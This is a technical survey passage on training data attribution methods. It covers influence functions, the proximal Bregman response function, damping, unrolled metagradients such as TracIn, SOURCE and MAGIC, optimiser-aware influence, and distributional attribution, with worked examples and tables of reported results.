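Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with the change in test loss under retraining from scratch, retraining from the trained weights, and the PBRF. These are the rank correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

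| Network | From scratch | From trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence function scores barely predict the results of retraining from scratch. They agree closely with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), except on LeNet, where the rank correlation was lower but the Pearson correlation was 0.93.

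Another of their experiments supports the idea that unfinished training accounts for part of the disagreement. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and measured the difference between the two results. For the fully connected network on FashionMNIST, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.52 with influence scores, compared with 0.24 when they only continued training without the example and 0.88 for the PBRF.

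### What damping does to the target

People usually add damping for numerical reasons. But the damping strength $\lambda$ also appears in the PBRF, where it determines how strongly the new model must resemble the old one, so changing $\lambda$ changes the quantity being estimated.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss is a quadratic with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The query's gradient is $(1,1)$. Training example A has the gradient $(5,0)$ and example B has $(0,0.2)$. The score $\nabla B^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell$, which is $n$ times the estimated effect of removal, is then

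$$\text{A: }\frac{5}{10+\lambda},\qquad \text{B: }\frac{0.2}{0.1+\lambda}.$$

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Without damping, B is four times as influential as A, but at $\lambda=1$, A is two and a half times as influential as B. Every row uses an exact inverse, so numerical error does not explain the change in ranking. B's effect comes from moving the parameters a long way in a flat direction, and damping penalises long movements. As $\lambda$ grows further, the ranking approaches the one given by the plain product of the gradients.

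One can also think of damping as a limit on training time. Bae and colleagues point out that stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to this kind of penalty. In the example, damping of 1 leaves 91% of the undamped movement along the steep direction and 9% along the flat one. Twenty gradient steps of size 0.05 would produce almost 100% of the movement along the steep direction and 9.5% along the flat one. A damped score therefore roughly describes the effect of a short period of further training, and a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a longer period.

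In practice, researchers seldom choose the damping value with such a period in mind. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their networks and 0.01 for the transformer. Stopping LiSSA before it converges also implicitly adds more damping.

### Whether the PBRF is the right question

Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF to include the features that had made influence functions disagree with retraining, so it is not surprising that the scores match it better than they match retraining. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the PBRF's objective as non-standard and tailored to be closer to influence functions. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the linearisation and the solver work well, but it does not show that the PBRF is worth estimating.

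Still, the comparison could have failed. Computing the PBRF means running an actual optimisation on a nonlinear network, and the formula could have predicted the result badly, as it began to do when Bae and colleagues removed larger groups. The PBRF is also well defined and local. It describes how this particular model would change if it had to fit one example less closely while otherwise staying much as it is. It excludes the benefits of longer training, and researchers can use it to check methods that need less computation. The idea has entered the wider literature, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the PBRF its own subsection.

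The people most likely to want this question answered have a finished model and want to inspect or repair it. For example, Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of a small MNIST training set random labels and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions approximate that score with less computation. Computing the PBRF also resembles trying to make a model forget one document without damaging the rest of its behaviour.

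The PBRF is poorly suited to choosing data for the next training run, or to determining whether the model would have acquired an ability without a certain source. An example might help the network learn a feature early in training that it now uses for thousands of other examples. A network retrained from scratch without that example might never learn the feature. But the PBRF starts from a network that already has it, and the penalty on changed predictions tends to preserve it. A copyright claimant who asks what would have happened if their work had not been used needs to know the result of retraining, and the correlations above suggest that influence functions do not provide this.

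### How long the predictions last

If influence functions describe a short period of further training, their predictions should become less accurate as training continues. Schioppa and colleagues tested this directly. They first proved a bound on how far two training runs can separate when they start from the same weights and one gives some examples slightly different weight:

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\|\;\le\;C\,\epsilon\,s\,\big(1+e^{2As}\big),\qquad s=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t .$$

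Here $s$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change. The bound grows exponentially with $s$. An upper bound can be far larger than the true distance, so they measured the distance for BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and kept the order of the batches and all other randomness the same in both runs. The distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

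They tested the predictions by reducing the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracking the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, influence scores correlated well with the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that it is incorrect to judge influence functions by retraining from scratch.

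The evidence is strong against scores computed once, at the start, but weaker against first-order methods in general. For a run of fixed length, the bound is still proportional to $\epsilon$, so a derivative of the final weights can exist even when it is very large. The scores in the experiment used only the gradients and curvature at the starting weights, so they could not account for where training went afterwards, as methods that differentiate through every update do.

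Schioppa and colleagues also used these short-lived predictions to correct errors. When BERT misclassified a sentence, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the right one, and fine-tuned the model for up to 50 steps. This corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples with the same wrong label. For the ResNet, whose influence scores had been less accurate, the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

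### Further training as the reference

Wei and colleagues make further training the definition. They consider someone who has downloaded a model and has the training data, but cannot repeat the original run or see its intermediate stages. Such a person cannot easily find out how much an example contributed to the model. They can find out how sensitive the model is to the example now, by training it a little more with and without that example. If $\theta^{(t)}$ and $\theta^{(t)}_{-k}$ are the weights after $t$ more steps on the full data and on the data without $z_k$, the reference score is

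$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta^{(t)}_{-k})-B(q;\theta^{(t)})\big],$$

where the expectation averages over random choices such as the order of the examples. The subtraction removes the effect of simply training for longer, as it did for the model that stopped at 3.

This target differs from the PBRF even in that example. The rate at which the PBRF responds to the weight of the 10 is 7, because the gradient at $\theta=3$ is −14 and the Hessian is 2. Wei and colleagues derive a more general formula for unfinished models, which replaces the gradient $\nabla\ell$ with

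$$\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)+\nabla^2\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated movement from further training on all the data. In the example, $\Delta$ is 1 and the corrected gradient is $-14+2=-12$, so the rate is 6, as it was at the true mean. Existing methods leave this correction out, and so did Wei and colleagues in their experiments, to stay consistent with earlier work.

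They compared several methods' scores with reference scores from further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a sentiment dataset, averaging each reference score over 100 random seeds. At first, the plain product of the training and query gradients usually agreed with the reference about as well as any method, but its agreement declined as training went on. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA held steady or improved, but never agreed as closely as the gradient product had at its best. This fits the damping example, where heavy damping corresponds to very little training and ranks examples much as the gradient product does.

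Agreement was much lower on the image and text datasets than on the tabular ones. LiSSA with the full Hessian did consistently worse than LiSSA with the Gauss–Newton matrix. DataInf, a faster method that is meant to include curvature, gave scores almost identical to the plain gradient product. Averaging the reference over more seeds always brought it closer to the methods' scores, so a comparison with a single run would have understated their accuracy.

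Further training is a more natural reference than the PBRF because it uses an ordinary training procedure, but someone still has to decide how long to train. Wei and colleagues leave this open. They note that the effect of one example may be too small to measure after very few steps, while after many steps the result may no longer be specific to the model the user started with.

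## Influence traced through the whole training run

Someone who kept the saved weights and batch order can trace an example's influence through the original run without further training. They can treat the run as one long calculation on the training data and differentiate the result with respect to that data.

Give each training example $z_k$ a weight $w_k$ that multiplies its loss every time training uses it. In the actual run, every weight was 1. Hold everything else fixed, including the initial parameters, the order of the batches and the step sizes. The final parameters $\theta_T$, after $T$ steps, are then a function of the weights, and the influence of $z_k$ on the query is

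$$\left.\frac{\partial B(q;\theta_T(w))}{\partial w_k}\right|_{w=(1,\dots,1)}.$$

Researchers call this derivative a metagradient because it is a gradient taken through training. As with the influence function, removing the example should change the behaviour by about the size of the metagradient, in the opposite direction. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that the definition does not require training to have converged, since it does not involve a minimum.

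### How a small change travels through later steps

In plain stochastic gradient descent, step $t$ adds up the weighted gradients of the examples in its batch, multiplies the sum by the step size $\eta_t$, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Suppose training uses $z_k$ only at step $s$. A small increase in its weight then changes the parameters after that step by $-\eta_s\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_s)$ per unit of weight.

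Every later step now starts from a slightly different place. If the parameters before step $t$ differ by a small amount $\delta_t$, the batch's gradient differs by $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at that point in the run. After the step, the difference is

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t.$$

The matrix $I-\eta_tH_t$ is the Jacobian of the step, the table of derivatives of the parameters after the step with respect to the parameters before it. Each later step multiplies the difference by another Jacobian, so the influence on the final behaviour is

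$$-\eta_s\,\nabla B(q;\theta_T)^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_s).$$

If training uses the example several times, one computes a term like this for each use and adds the terms up. This calculation is called unrolling, and Satoshi Hara and colleagues used it for attribution in 2019.

The Jacobian shrinks the difference where the loss curves gently upward, so later training partly undoes the change. It enlarges the difference where the loss curves downward, and over thousands of steps the difference can become enormous.

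Unrolling also contains the classical influence function as a special case. If full-batch gradient descent stays near a minimum with constant curvature $H$, and the step size is small enough, the example makes the same contribution at every step. The contributions form a geometric series,

$$-\eta\left[I+(I-\eta H)+(I-\eta H)^2+\cdots\right]\nabla\ell = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell.$$

### A run with two identical examples

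Let the model be one number $\theta$, starting at 0. The training set contains two identical examples with target 4, and the loss is half the squared distance, $\frac12(\theta-4)^2$. Training uses one copy per step with a step size of 0.5, so each step covers half the remaining distance to 4. The two steps move $\theta$ from 0 to 2 and then to 3. The behaviour is the final value of $\theta$.

With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two copies, the final value is

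$$\theta_2 = 2w_1+2w_2-w_1w_2.$$

Setting either weight to 0 gives 2, and setting both to 0 gives 0. The table compares these effects with the unrolled derivatives and with TracIn's sums of gradient products.

| Measure | Earlier copy | Later copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in $\theta$ when one copy is removed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrolled derivative | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TracIn | 2 | 1 | 3 |

TracIn gives the earlier copy a score of 2 because that copy moved $\theta$ by 2. But the later step covers half of whatever distance remains, so it would have moved $\theta$ by 2 instead of 1 if the earlier copy had been missing. Removing the earlier copy therefore changes the final $\theta$ by only 1. This is 2 multiplied by the later step's Jacobian, $1-0.5=0.5$, and TracIn leaves out this multiplication. Its scores, like the in-run Shapley values, divide up the actual movement of $\theta$, so they add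 up to 3.

The unrolled derivatives correctly predict the effect of removing either copy alone, because the formula for $\theta_2$ is linear in each weight separately. But their sum predicts that removing both copies lowers $\theta$ by 2, when it actually falls by 3. The difference comes from the term $-w_1w_2$. Each copy has an influence of 1 when the other is present and 2 when the other is absent, and a derivative taken at the full dataset measures only the first.

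"Removal" here means skipping the step that used the missing copy. If the run instead took both steps on the remaining copy, $\theta$ would still end at 3, and the effect of removal would be 0. Anyone who compares unrolled scores with retraining therefore has to decide whether to skip the removed example's steps or use other examples in them.

### Shortcuts: TracIn and SOURCE

For a general query, the idealised TracIn estimate of the effect of removing $z_k$ is

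$$\sum_{t\,:\,z_k\text{ used}}\eta_t\,\nabla B(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_t).$$

This method replaces unrolling's product of Jacobians with the identity matrix and takes the query's gradient at the time of the step instead of at the end of training, so it needs no second derivatives. It most accurately estimates the effect of removing an example when little training follows the step.

SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), keeps an approximate version of the product. It divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as steady within each one. In a direction with average curvature $c$, an example that pulls with constant strength $g$ for $K$ steps then moves the parameters by

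$$\eta g\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta c)^j=\frac{g}{c}\left[1-(1-\eta c)^K\right]\approx\frac{g}{c}\left[1-e^{-\eta cK}\right].$$

In a long segment, the bracket approaches 1 and the result approaches $g/c$, the influence function. In a short segment or a flat direction, the result is close to $\eta Kg$, the plain gradient product. Each later segment then shrinks the movement by its own factor of $e^{-\eta cK}$. SOURCE applies this formula to large networks using EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the curvature.

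If we treat the two-example run as a single segment, the curvature is 1 and the average pull is 3. Each copy supplies half of that pull, so SOURCE estimates the derivative for each copy as $1.5\,(1-e^{-1})=0.95$, while the true value is 1. Averaging discards the order of the copies, which is harmless here. In general, the error depends on how much the gradients and curvature vary within a segment. The paper reports that SOURCE is especially effective when a network has not converged or has gone through several training stages.

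### Exact metagradients: MAGIC and REPLAY

Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's *MAGIC* removes these approximations. Training is a sequence of differentiable operations, so ordinary automatic differentiation software could in principle compute the metagradient, but it stores the intermediate results of every operation. This would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

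Their algorithm, REPLAY, works backwards through the run one step at a time.

1. Compute the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the final state. The state includes the parameters and whatever else the optimiser carries between steps, such as running averages of past gradients.
2. Load the state and the batch from just before the last step, and differentiate that single step. This gives the contribution of each example in the batch, and also the sensitivity of the final behaviour to the earlier state.
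3. Repeat for each preceding step, and add up each example's contributions.

In the two-example run, the sensitivity at the end is 1. The last step contributes $0.5\times2\times1=1$ for the later copy. That step's Jacobian halves the sensitivity to 0.5, so the earlier step contributes $0.5\times4\times0.5=1$.

This procedure needs the training states in reverse order, and a large run has too many to store. REPLAY saves only some of them and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of training with the same data order and randomness. It divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, and divides each segment again on reaching it. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and takes about as much computation as $1+\log_k T$ training runs. With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, that is roughly 30 saved states instead of 1,000, and about four training runs.

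REPLAY computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding error, because it does not approximate the Hessian or assume convergence. Its predictions about removing data are still linear, so they remain approximate and, in the example, still miss a third of the effect of removing both copies.

MAGIC also predicts the result of a single training run with fixed randomness, whereas most earlier methods aim to predict the average over new runs. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across the retrained models. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while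 the baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true values, while the baselines' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

Part of this gap exists because TRAK was not designed to predict a single run with a fixed seed. But the scores near 1 do not depend on the comparison with TRAK, and they show that the effects of removing small random subsets are close to additive in these settings.

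The method needs one backward pass through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 query this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and the baselines took 20 to 100 times as long. With many queries the baselines are faster, because they can reuse most of their work. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) studies how queries can share backward passes.

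The other requirement is that the derivative should not change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Engstrom and Ilyas call this metasmoothness, and standard training often lacks it. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, many of the metagradients were infinite. They made a ResNet-9 much smoother by widening it, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its outputs, which slightly reduced its accuracy. Another remedy in *MAGIC* is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data from those steps gets no score. Both remedies change the training to suit the attribution method, so MAGIC cannot always explain a model already trained in the usual way.

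### Errors from the optimiser and the learning rate

Most large models are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so the Jacobian $I-\eta_tH_t$ is wrong for these runs. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, from May 2026, measures how much this matters. Its target is the change in validation loss when one example is left out of one update and the rest of the run is repeated. The paper sorts the possible errors into three kinds: a formula that does not match the training procedure, approximations within the formula, and numerical noise from the hardware.

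To fix the mismatch, the paper derives AdamW-influence, which carries the perturbation through the optimiser's two running averages as well as the parameters. This takes about three times the memory and computation. The paper compares the method and the standard formula with the true effects of removing single examples, measured by retraining without each of 200 examples in turn for the two digit classifiers and 50 for the two language models. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates reported for each model.

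| Model | Learning rate | Standard formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

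Matching the optimiser helped in every case, and for GPT-2 it nearly doubled the correlation. The largest relative gain, from 0.015 to 0.090, means little because both values are low. The learning rate mattered about as much as the optimiser, and scores were more accurate for examples used near the end of a run. Larger steps make each linear approximation worse, and errors accumulate over more steps when more of the run remains.

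The high correlations at low learning rates are less encouraging than they look, because a linear approximation describes training well when a network barely trains. The MNIST runs lasted fewer than a hundred steps, and AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 0.00001, those networks can hardly have learned anything.

The paper attributes most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but AdamW-influence also replaces each Hessian with an average of products of the examples' gradients. The experiments do not separate these two sources of error. In the two-example run, this substitute would give a curvature of 4 instead of 1 at the later step. The Jacobian would become $1-0.5\times4=-1$, and the earlier copy would get a score of −2, which has the wrong sign. That run is a harsh test, with large steps and a badly fitted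 model, but it shows that the substitute can cause more error than the first-order approximation.

The same paper offers a way to estimate, without retraining, which examples' scores are least reliable. Its error proxy estimates the linearisation error at each step and propagates that estimate through the rest of the run. The proxy's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 across about 5,000 training images in each of four MNIST settings. The proxy ranks the scores by reliability but does not bound their errors.

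In the authors' experiments, selecting data during training worked best when they looked only a few steps ahead. They scored candidate images by their effect $K$ steps later, and the best $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### When exact derivatives stop predicting

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of their training data was web text, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as one multiplication, verbal procedures and code traces. The test consisted of 200 problems that add and then multiply, a type the models never trained on. The larger model eventually solved all 200.

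Attribution through a full run of the smaller model failed. The running metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each step as REPLAY moved backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, which is beyond the range of standard 32-bit arithmetic. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers, and the largest finite one was about $5\times10^{30}$. Taken literally, that score means that removing a single block of 512 tokens would change the loss by that amount. A derivative that large could be correct and still be useless for predicting the effect of a removal, because it would hold only for an extremely small change in weight. Schioppa and colleagues had seen the same kind of exponential separation between runs.

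Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the running metagradient. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 on one seed and 0.17 on the other. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither value is distinguishable from chance. Because the capped scores are no longer exact metagradients, this result doesn't show how well exact metagradients would do.

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained it for 100 more steps from each, and attributed only those steps. They checked the scores 48 times, each time removing 1% of the blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the fourth, where the model was just starting to solve test problems. On two of the windows they checked for the 152-million-parameter model, plain gradient products at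 the starting checkpoint scored only 0.21 and 0.13.

With the smaller model, they varied the training recipe.

| What varied | Setting | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, with 256 blocks per step | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| | 200 | 0.28 |
| | 400 | −0.08 |
| Blocks per step | 64 | 0.08 |
| | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Constant added inside AdamW's square root | 0 | scores not finite |
| | 0.000001 | 0.96 |

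The constant in the last two rows matters because the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. A larger constant might have made the full-run scores less extreme, but at 0.0001 and 0.01 the model no longer learned arithmetic at all. The effects of batch size and run length are hard to separate because smaller batches meant more steps for the same data, and all the windows with 512 blocks per step lasted only 25 steps.

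These results also make the good scores at 152 million parameters limited evidence about the model's own training. The original run used batches of 64 and a decaying learning rate, while the 100-step continuations used batches of 512 and a constant rate. Their scores therefore predict the effect of removing data from a specially arranged continuation, and attribution failed on the smaller model with batches of 64. Changing the batch size, optimiser or damping also left the rankings of the same blocks almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09.

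### Influence at different stages

A single score for the whole run doesn't show when an example mattered. Stagewise attribution gives each example separate scores for different periods of training. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an example's influence can change sign between periods.

The two-example run shows how this can happen. Suppose the behaviour is the loss on a query with target 2, again half the squared distance. The earlier copy moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2 and lowers this loss from 2 to 0. The later copy, though identical, moves $\theta$ from 2 to 3 and raises the loss to 0.5. But removing either copy leaves $\theta$ at 2 and lowers the final loss from 0.5 to 0, so both are equally harmful by the end of the run. The definition of a stagewise score therefore has to specify when the behaviour is measured as well as when the example acts.

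Lee and colleagues measured the behaviour at the end of each 100-step continuation. Before the model could solve any test problems, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Once it solved 174 of the 200, this ratio was 1.4. The ratio for isolated facts peaked in between, at 2.4, when the model solved 89. The ratio for web text rose from 0.2 to 0.8 over the same period.

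But worked examples and isolated facts were about as over-represented among the most harmful blocks. The figures therefore show which kinds of data moved the loss most at each stage, in either direction. To find out whether the model needed a format, Lee and colleagues removed all data in that format from a longer continuation. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. Worked examples were the only format that matched the test, so some of their effect may come from teaching the model how to lay out an answer.

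### When the model shapes its later data

Everything so far assumes that the later batches don't depend on what the model has learned. In reinforcement learning they do, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. The same is true when a language model trains on its own responses. An early success changes the model, which then produces different training data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, a 2026 paper by Amit Kiran Rege, distinguishes two counterfactuals for such cases. Replay changes the weight of an update and then repeats the recorded later data. A conditional intervention keeps the history up to and including the update, changes the update's weight, and lets the altered learner collect new data. Rege proposes the conditional intervention as the estimand. It applies to a single occurrence of an example, because the same content can have different consequences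 at different times.

Let $u$ be a possible sequence of later data. Write $Q^\epsilon(u)$ for its probability, given the history so far, when the weight of the update changes by $\epsilon$, and $F^\epsilon(u)$ for the final performance if that sequence occurs. The expected performance is the sum of $Q^\epsilon(u)F^\epsilon(u)$ over all sequences. By the product rule, its derivative at $\epsilon=0$ is

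$$\sum_u Q^0(u)\,\frac{dF^\epsilon(u)}{d\epsilon}\;+\;\sum_u\frac{dQ^\epsilon(u)}{d\epsilon}\,F^0(u).$$

The left sum is the average influence under replay, which unrolling can compute. The right sum is the effect of the change in the data the learner sees, and replay omits this effect. The two counterfactuals can give influences of opposite sign, as Rege shows with a bandit, a simple problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards.

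A fixed log may not contain enough information to calculate the missing sum. Suppose that after some update, a user gives the learner either useful or useless feedback, with equal chance. The learner ends with a performance of 1 after useful feedback and 0 after useless feedback, whether or not it made the earlier update, so the update's replay effect is zero. In one case, the user would have behaved the same way if the learner had skipped the update. In another, skipping it would have led the user to always give useless feedback. No number of logs from the original learner can distinguish these cases, but skipping the update changes expected performance by 0 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Rege proves more generally that even complete knowledge of the original learner's future data and of every replay response does not always determine the intervention's effect.

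He also identifies a case where logs are enough. The learner must affect its later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices must be known, and the original learner must have had some chance of taking every action that the altered one might take. Suppose the original learner chooses option A with probability 0.8 and option B otherwise, and skipping an update would lower the probability of A to 0.5. If final performance averages 0.9 after A and 0.4 after B, reweighting the logged outcomes shows that skipping the update would lower expected performance from 0.80 to 0.65.

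Training a language model on its own responses to a fixed set of prompts, with a fixed grader, resembles this case because the model's probability for each response is known. But for long responses, the ratios between the two sets of probabilities can become extreme, and a few logged responses would then dominate the estimate. If the prompts come from users who react to the model in unknown ways, reweighting fails, and one would have to run the altered learner to find out what data it would have been trained on.

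## Influence when the same data can yield different models

Unrolling keeps the original run's starting weights and batch order. Training software normally draws both at random, so training twice on the same data produces two different models. The model's output on a query therefore varies from run to run, and the effect of a training example can mean several things.

Let $r$ be all the random choices in a training run, and $B_r(\mathcal{D})$ the behaviour of the model trained on $\mathcal{D}$ with those choices. There are three natural estimands for the effect of removing $z_k$.

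- The effect on this run is $B_r(\mathcal{D}\setminus z_k)-B_r(\mathcal{D})$, with the same $r$ in both terms. MAGIC predicts this.
- The effect on the average run is the mean of that difference over $r$. Li and colleagues' general definition of influence takes this mean.
- The effect on the distribution is the difference between the whole spread of outputs with the example and the whole spread without it.

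### Two seeds and three answers

Suppose one of two equally likely seeds, A and B, determines the random choices. The table gives three invented cases. Its last column is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Case | Outputs with the example (A, B) | Outputs without it (A, B) | Effect of removal on each run | Change in mean | Distance between distributions |
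|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Split | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −2, +2 | 0 | 0 |

In the split case, the output is always 0 without the example, and +1 or −1 with equal chance with it. The mean effect is 0, although the example changes the output of every run. In the swap case, removing the example reverses the output of every run but leaves the distribution of outputs the same, so comparing the two distributions can't reveal the change in any one run, even if both are known exactly.

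Reusing a seed is not enough to hold the randomness fixed when an example is removed. If the batch size stays the same, the removal can shift later examples into different batches. To isolate the effect of the removal, one has to keep the original order and leave a gap where the example was.

### Distributional attribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose the third estimand as the goal. If $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of the behaviour over training runs on $\mathcal{D}$, the distributional influence of $z_k$ is

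$$\Delta\big(\mu_{\mathcal{D}},\,\mu_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z_k}\big),$$

where the user chooses the measure of difference $\Delta$. Their three examples are the difference in means, the increase in variance after removal, and the Wasserstein distance. For the split case these give 0, −1 and 1.

To estimate it, they train several models on the full data, use unrolling to predict how each would respond to the removal, shift each model by its predicted response, and compare the shifted collection with the original. They update this prediction alongside the weights at every step, so they don't have to store the training run, as REPLAY's backward pass does. However, they need a separate vector for each example or group under study.

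They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. After they removed a fixed subset of the data, the predicted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of retrained models, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. In a regression with a single input, different points were most influential under the two measures. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the mean only modestly but made the retrained models differ much more from each other. Such a point could matter a great deal to someone who wants a reliable training procedure.

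Another experiment compared single-run and average scores for choosing data to delete. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and used influence functions to find the 5,000 most harmful images, either separately for each seed or by average score over the ten models. They then deleted those images and retrained with the same seeds. Both methods improved test accuracy, but using the average scores improved it more overall. If influence functions predicted individual runs well, choosing images separately for each seed should have worked better. But averaging ten sets of scores also reduces their noise, so the result is weaker evidence that influence functions estimate the average effect accurately. The experiment also tests only the mean of the distribution, not its other features.

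Variation between runs may also explain why attribution scores seem to predict leave-one-out effects poorly. Suppose removing an example lowers the average output by 0.01, while outputs from different runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured the output on one query after removing different examples. Predicted and actual outputs had a correlation close to 0 for individual runs, but correlated strongly when averaged over many seeds. The plotted predictions came from unrolling, so they don't show that influence functions would have done as well on the larger networks where Basu and colleagues found low correlations.

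The same variation affects Dai and Gifford's 1,282 retrained diffusion models, since part of each change in an image may come from the new training run rather than the deletion. But their counterfactual radius, which is a maximum over deletions, was smaller for 1,024 deletions than for 256, whereas noise of a constant size would tend to make it larger.

### Influence functions without a unique minimum

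Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that unrolling converges to influence functions without assuming a convex loss. The training loss may have many minima, including whole valleys of equally good weights. If a run ends at a local minimum $\theta^*$, the change in weights that unrolling predicts for removing $z_k$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[H(\theta^*)^{+}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta^*)+v\Big].$$

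Here $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian along curved directions and maps flat ones to zero. The vector $v$ is some movement along the flat directions.

The tiny network that predicts $ab\,x$ shows why a unique minimum is unnecessary. Suppose it has two training examples, both with input 1, and their targets are 0 and 2. Every pair with $ab=1$ is a minimum, so one run may end at $(1,1)$ and another at $(2,\tfrac12)$. At both points, the formula predicts that removing the example with target 2 will lower the output by 0.5. The output actually falls by 1, and the prediction is too small because of the same extrapolation error that appeared for the mean of four numbers.

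The theorem needs the following conditions.

- Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches. The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and cannot change abruptly. The weights and the unrolled response also stay bounded.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, and every nonzero curvature exceeds some fixed positive number.
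- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps settles fast enough, and does so uniformly over starting points.

These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, but they exclude runs that stop early, keep a constant step size or use Adam. If a run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the response is expected to diverge. Influence functions also omit $v$, which can depend on the path that training took. On the concrete data, omitting $v$ hardly mattered, and the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

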